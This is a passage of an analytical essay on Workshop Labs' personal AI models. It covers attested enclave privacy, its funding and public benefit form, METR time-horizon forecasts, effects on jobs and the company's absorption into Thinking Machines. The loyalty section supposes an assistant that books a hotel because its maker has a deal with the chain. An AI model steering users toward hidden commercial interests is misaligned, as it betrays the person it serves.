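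5. When the user wants to ask something, the key unlocks the model inside an enclave. The question and the answer both travel encrypted.

The proof in the first step is called remote attestation. When an enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software in it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's device checks the signature to confirm that the hardware is genuine, then compares the fingerprint with the one in a public log. If Workshop Labs had secretly added a line of code that sent it copies of users' emails, the fingerprints would not match and the connection would fail.

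Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is harmless. A company could publish the fingerprint of a program that leaks data, and every check would pass, so somebody has to read the code. Tinfoil says its own software is open source but its customers' programs don't have to be. Users of a closed program therefore depend on whoever has inspected it. Workshop Labs planned an audit of Silo, but no audit report appears to be public.

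Users had to trust several other things:

- The chipmakers, Intel or AMD for the main processor and Nvidia for the graphics chips. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves, often by getting physical access to the machine.
- The software on their own device, which sees everything before encrypting it.
- Whoever held the originals. Silo protected the copy of an email that the user uploaded, but the email provider still had its own.

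This still requires far less trust than an ordinary AI service does. Drago thinks users shouldn't have to believe a company's promise not to look, and the difference matters most when a company changes hands, because a new owner can rewrite a privacy policy but can't open a model that only the user's key unlocks. Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines the month after Tinfoil published its post.

The protection also slowed training only slightly. Workshop Labs timed five short training runs and estimated from them that the protection would add 11 minutes, or about 9%, to a two-hour job. Five runs is a small sample, and the estimate assumes that the slowdown stays steady over a long job. But even if the real figure were twice as high, a law firm with confidential files would hardly notice. The company also reported more than 50 full training runs in a closed beta, which is better evidence that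 Silo could finish real work.

A provider that can't see the data also can't see when someone is training a model for something dangerous. Tinfoil suggests running the moderation rules inside the enclave too. Attestation would then prove that the rules are in force, and no human moderator would read anything. That could block known kinds of misuse, but a new kind would be hard to investigate without seeing examples.

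### Was the model loyal to its user?

Privacy stops a provider from using a person's data against them, but the model can still give advice that serves somebody else. Docker's example was an assistant that books a hotel because the AI company has a deal with the chain. Drago said a model should either answer in the user's interest or make clear when it isn't, and should label any advertisement plainly.

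Docker doubted that consumers would pay for this, since they mostly choose free services with ads, and the ads work better when people can't recognize them. Drago agreed that this was the default future and said it was the reason the company existed. His model was Apple, which earns money by selling people a device and so wants the device to work for them. In his company's early conversations, he said, people were more reluctant to hand over a lot of data when they didn't know whether the product worked for them.

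Charging users gives a company a reason to be loyal to them, but user alignment also requires a model that has learned what the person values, which is harder than copying their writing style. Sent emails show what someone did, including what they did in a hurry or because their boss insisted, so a model trained on them could learn the person's habits and miss their values. Still, Drago has a good reason for wanting more than one generic model, because if every judge consulted the same system, any flaw in it would affect every court.

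Workshop Labs does not appear to have published any results on user alignment. An obvious test would have been to give people two answers, one from their own trained model and one from a generic model with access to the same documents, and ask which was closer to what they would have decided.

### Legal form, money and customers

Workshop Labs was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Drago described the purpose as a duty "not to automate people", which the legal documents express as enhancing economic opportunity. He thought this was safer than a vague commitment to benefit humanity, which a company could claim to meet while automating everyone. But customers generally can't sue to enforce such a purpose, and Drago put at least as much weight on hiring people who believed in the mission and on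 technical guarantees.

The company went through the first program run by Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator for AI security startups. Seldon Labs says it supported the change to this legal form. The startups in that group together raised more than $10 million. Esben Kran, a co-founder of the accelerator who was raising money for a second program at the time, credited it with making Workshop Labs' "successful round" possible and with at least $565,000 of direct investment across the group. There seems to be no public figure for Workshop Labs alone.

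Little is public about its customers either. Tinfoil wrote in March 2026 that these customers were sending in sensitive data to fine-tune large open-weight models, but did not name any of them.

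## Could a product company keep people economically relevant?

Drago and Laine used the personal computer as their model of a technology that changes incentives. Without it, they argued, computers would have kept helping large companies and bureaucracies consolidate power. Personal computers made individuals more capable and let startups challenge established firms. This required no legislation, because people bought the machines.

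The case for starting a company instead of campaigning is that a good tool gives its user bargaining power while campaigners are still trying to persuade the government. If enough people have such tools, states and companies also keep what Drago and Laine call "unlegislated incentives to care about humans", which a later government can't simply repeal.

Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, disputes the premise. The essays link to its sales pitch, in which the company measures its market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Mechanize argues that inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist, no matter who tries to direct them, and that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Drago and Laine concede that tools which leave part of a job to a person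 may be uncompetitive in the long run, but they reject the view that only permanent solutions are worth having. Mechanize's argument is much stronger on whether full automation will come than on when, and Drago and Laine were only trying to change the timing by a few years.

A few years may still be too short for a product to spread widely. The personal computer reached the mass market in 1977 but took until around 2000 to reach half of American households. Chatbots spread far faster because nobody had to buy hardware. But a model trained on a person's own files takes more setup than a chatbot, and Workshop Labs' closed beta was small.

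### How much time is there?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given probability. In early 2025 the horizon was doubling every seven months. From that rate, Drago and Laine projected that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time.

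The trend has sped up since. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 had the horizon doubling about every 129 days. The essays' arithmetic also looks generous. The best model of March 2025 had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, and getting from there to a month takes almost seven years only if a month means 730 hours, day and night. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from the same 15 minutes, the projected dates are:

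| Doubling time | 730-hour month | 167-hour month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Around the end of 2031 | Autumn 2030 |
| 129 days | Spring 2029 | Summer 2028 |

So on well-defined software work, the founders probably had about half the time they thought, though the measurements behind this are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

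The rate of growth is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace AI's horizons grow by that factor in about five months.

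Drago and Laine expected vague, context-rich work to resist automation longer, because it is hard to collect data on such work or build training exercises that reward doing it well. They thought this would give people at least a few years. They never expected clean software tasks to protect anyone.

So far they have been right about the order. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, included more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

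In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which uses data from real work. Performance varied widely across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

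In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) concludes from such data that real work is nothing like the benchmarks. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September's best models on METR's scale and about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI, a ratio of 133. But that ratio compares the best models with whichever ones OpenAI's staff were using. It falls to 33 when Naam matches the models.

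A time lag is more useful here than a ratio. METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and OpenAI's agents reached roughly that level on real research tasks in October 2026, about fourteen months later. Naam's 12 minutes at 80% is close to the level on METR's clean tasks in March 2025, about nineteen months earlier. The true lag may be shorter, because METR times people who are new to a task, while an OpenAI researcher who knows the code would finish the same task sooner. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and probably choose harder ones as the agents improve.

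A lag of a year or two is worth having, and if it lasts, it would move the dates in the table to around 2030. It also supports the founders' claim that context is what AI lacks. But the success rate on OpenAI's messy tasks doubled in seven months. People there still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report in the same series. But few jobs consist mainly of decisions like these.

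### Would a personal model replace its owner?

A model that has learned a person's judgment can do some of their work without them. Silo stopped the provider from exploiting this, but an employer can still do so without breaking into anything, by making a trained model a condition of the job and keeping the key when the employee leaves.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and weaker agents gained most, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality slipped a little. The assistant seems to have passed the best agents' know-how to everyone else, and the company did not pay the best agents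 extra for it.

Experience has held its value better elsewhere. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment had fallen for workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI, while it had held steady or grown for older workers in the same occupations. They suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with practice.

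The two findings are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the work leaves a record. A support center stores every conversation and whether the customer's problem was solved, so the employer already owns the expertise in a form that a model can learn. A site manager's sense of which subcontractor is about to quit mostly goes unrecorded. This is a problem for a product like Garden, which worked by getting people to record more of what they know. Users who held their own keys would benefit, but employees whose boss held the keys would have recorded the knowledge that made them hard to replace.

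A rival can also learn a skill without anyone's files if real events show which answers were right. Forecasting is a clear example because it looks like pure judgment. Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, trains language models to predict world events. A model can learn this by comparing its predictions with what happened, so superforecasters, the best human forecasters, couldn't have prevented it by keeping their notes private. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the top AI systems as approaching superforecasters' accuracy.

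Drago and Laine's partial answer is that AI companies have less reason to master a task that people already do well and cheaply. If personal models made people better and cheaper at local, awkward work, the labs might put their effort elsewhere. That is plausible for a small trade like pricing repairs to old houses, but much less so for law or accounting, where total wages are enormous and a lab needs to solve the problem only once.

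They concede that augmentation may also widen inequality, because it helps most at the frontier of a field, where AI is still patchy. In a footnote they consider the opposite case, in which office jobs vanish while manual jobs survive for a few years. That would make wages more equal, but they think it could destabilize society.

The support-center result suggests a third possibility. The assistant narrowed the gap between good and bad workers by making skill matter less. Wages might become more equal as a result, but for the founders' purposes that could be worse than inequality, because workers have little bargaining power when any novice with the same software can replace them.

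### Who owns the chips and the base model?

A personal model is a modified copy of a base model somebody else trained, and it usually runs on chips somebody else owns. Drago and Laine hoped every home would eventually have a graphics chip, as happened with computers. They explained that this hasn't happened because running a model is cheap when a provider pools many users' requests, which an individual can't do.

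Size makes it harder. Thinking Machines' open-weight model Inkling has 975 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need about 490 gigabytes, some fifteen times the memory of a high-end gaming card. Training such a model is even harder. Inkling was trained on 45 trillion tokens and uses 41 billion parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb its main training run would take a thousand Nvidia H200 chips most of a year. The essays mention Prime Intellect, which trains models on computers scattered among many owners, but this approach still requires someone to supply the chips.

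Open weights reduce the dependence a good deal, because nobody can recall a model once it is public, and hosting companies have to compete on price to run it. A developer can still decide not to publish its next model, but users would still have their data and could train another base model on it. Control of the data therefore matters more to a user than control of any particular model, which will be out of date within a year.

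The cost of using AI remains a problem. Drago and Laine were worried about $20,000 a year. According to OpenAI, its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices by October 2026, which would add up to $20,000 in just over eight working days. Udinmwen says the heaviest users go through up to $23,000 a day.

Whether that spending leaves everyone else unable to compete depends on how much extra intelligence is worth. Drago and Laine say they know of no general argument either way. In a race, such as quantitative finance, being slightly smarter can win everything. But extra intelligence helps very little when the work depends on a particular fact. More computing won't reveal which street has bad drains if nobody has recorded it. So a cheap personal model could compete in local work but would probably lose wherever a slight advantage decides the winner.

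*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a problem that would remain even if everybody had a good model and the chips to run it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part, so making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. Personal agents could be perfectly loyal and still leave their owners with less to do, because an owner who checks every decision will lose business to one who doesn't. The criticism comes from allies, as David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, reviewed drafts of the essays and helped to phrase their aim of extending the period in which powerful actors need people. A product can serve that aim for a while, but its maker can't stop customers from delegating too much, and will probably earn more when they do.

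### The move to Thinking Machines

Workshop Labs joined Thinking Machines in April 2026, a year after the essays came out. According to Contrary Research, former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with five others, including John Schulman and Lilian Weng.

"Joined" can mean that a lab bought a startup outright, bought its technology, or only hired its people. According to Laine's MATS profile, he works at Thinking Machines and "previously co-founded Workshop Labs", which is consistent with all three. The type of deal matters for the promise not to automate people, because a public benefit purpose binds the directors of the company that adopted it and doesn't follow employees to a new job. Even in a full purchase, the new owner would control the company and could usually change its charter.

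Silo's privacy guarantees could stop a new owner from reading a user's model, but not from shutting down the servers. The finished weights never left the enclave in readable form, so after a shutdown the user would have lost the model and kept only the original files.

The lab's appeal is easy to see, because its stated aims sound much like Drago and Laine's. Thinking Machines Lab says it wants everyone to be able to make AI work for their own "unique needs and goals", and complains that today's systems are hard to customize. Its stated mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment", and the Inkling announcement links that phrase to the lab's essay "The Future Worth Building Is Human".

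The lab's products also cover more of the essays' wish list than Workshop Labs could:

- Tinker lets customers fine-tune large models while the lab handles the machinery of spreading the work over many chips. It competed directly with Trellis.
- Inkling, released on July 15, 2026 with its full weights, can be fine-tuned on Tinker. Workshop Labs had depended on Moonshot AI for a model of this size.
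- The lab has previewed a system for interactive collaboration between people and AI, an area that Workshop Labs had left alone.

On this evidence, the mission gained resources. Workshop Labs had hoped other companies would keep publishing good models, and it became part of Thinking Machines, which publishes them. Anyone can download Inkling without paying Thinking Machines.

But the lab's website lists Inkling and Tinker, and not Garden, Trellis or Silo. Tinker suits customers who can write their own training code, such as Mantic, which has used it since it launched. It doesn't suit a self-employed estimator with a folder of old quotes, the kind of person Garden was for. Tinker's customers also send their data to a service the lab runs, so unless the lab adopts something like Silo, they have to trust the company not to look at it. Workshop Labs' most distinctive features, privacy from the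 provider and loyalty to one person, have no obvious successor in either product.

The other loss is independence. In September 2026 Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, citing The Information). An earlier report in The Information, *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, put the valuation at $40 billion or more. Nvidia benefits from open models because every company that runs one needs chips, so its money might well support diffusion for now. But investors who pay that much will expect large profits, and the biggest customers for AI are employers. If employers start asking for software that replaces staff, a small group of former founders will have little say in whether Thinking Machines builds it.

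The founders haven't given up on persuasion. Drago and Laine run a research stream together at MATS, on policy, governance, strategy and forecasting.
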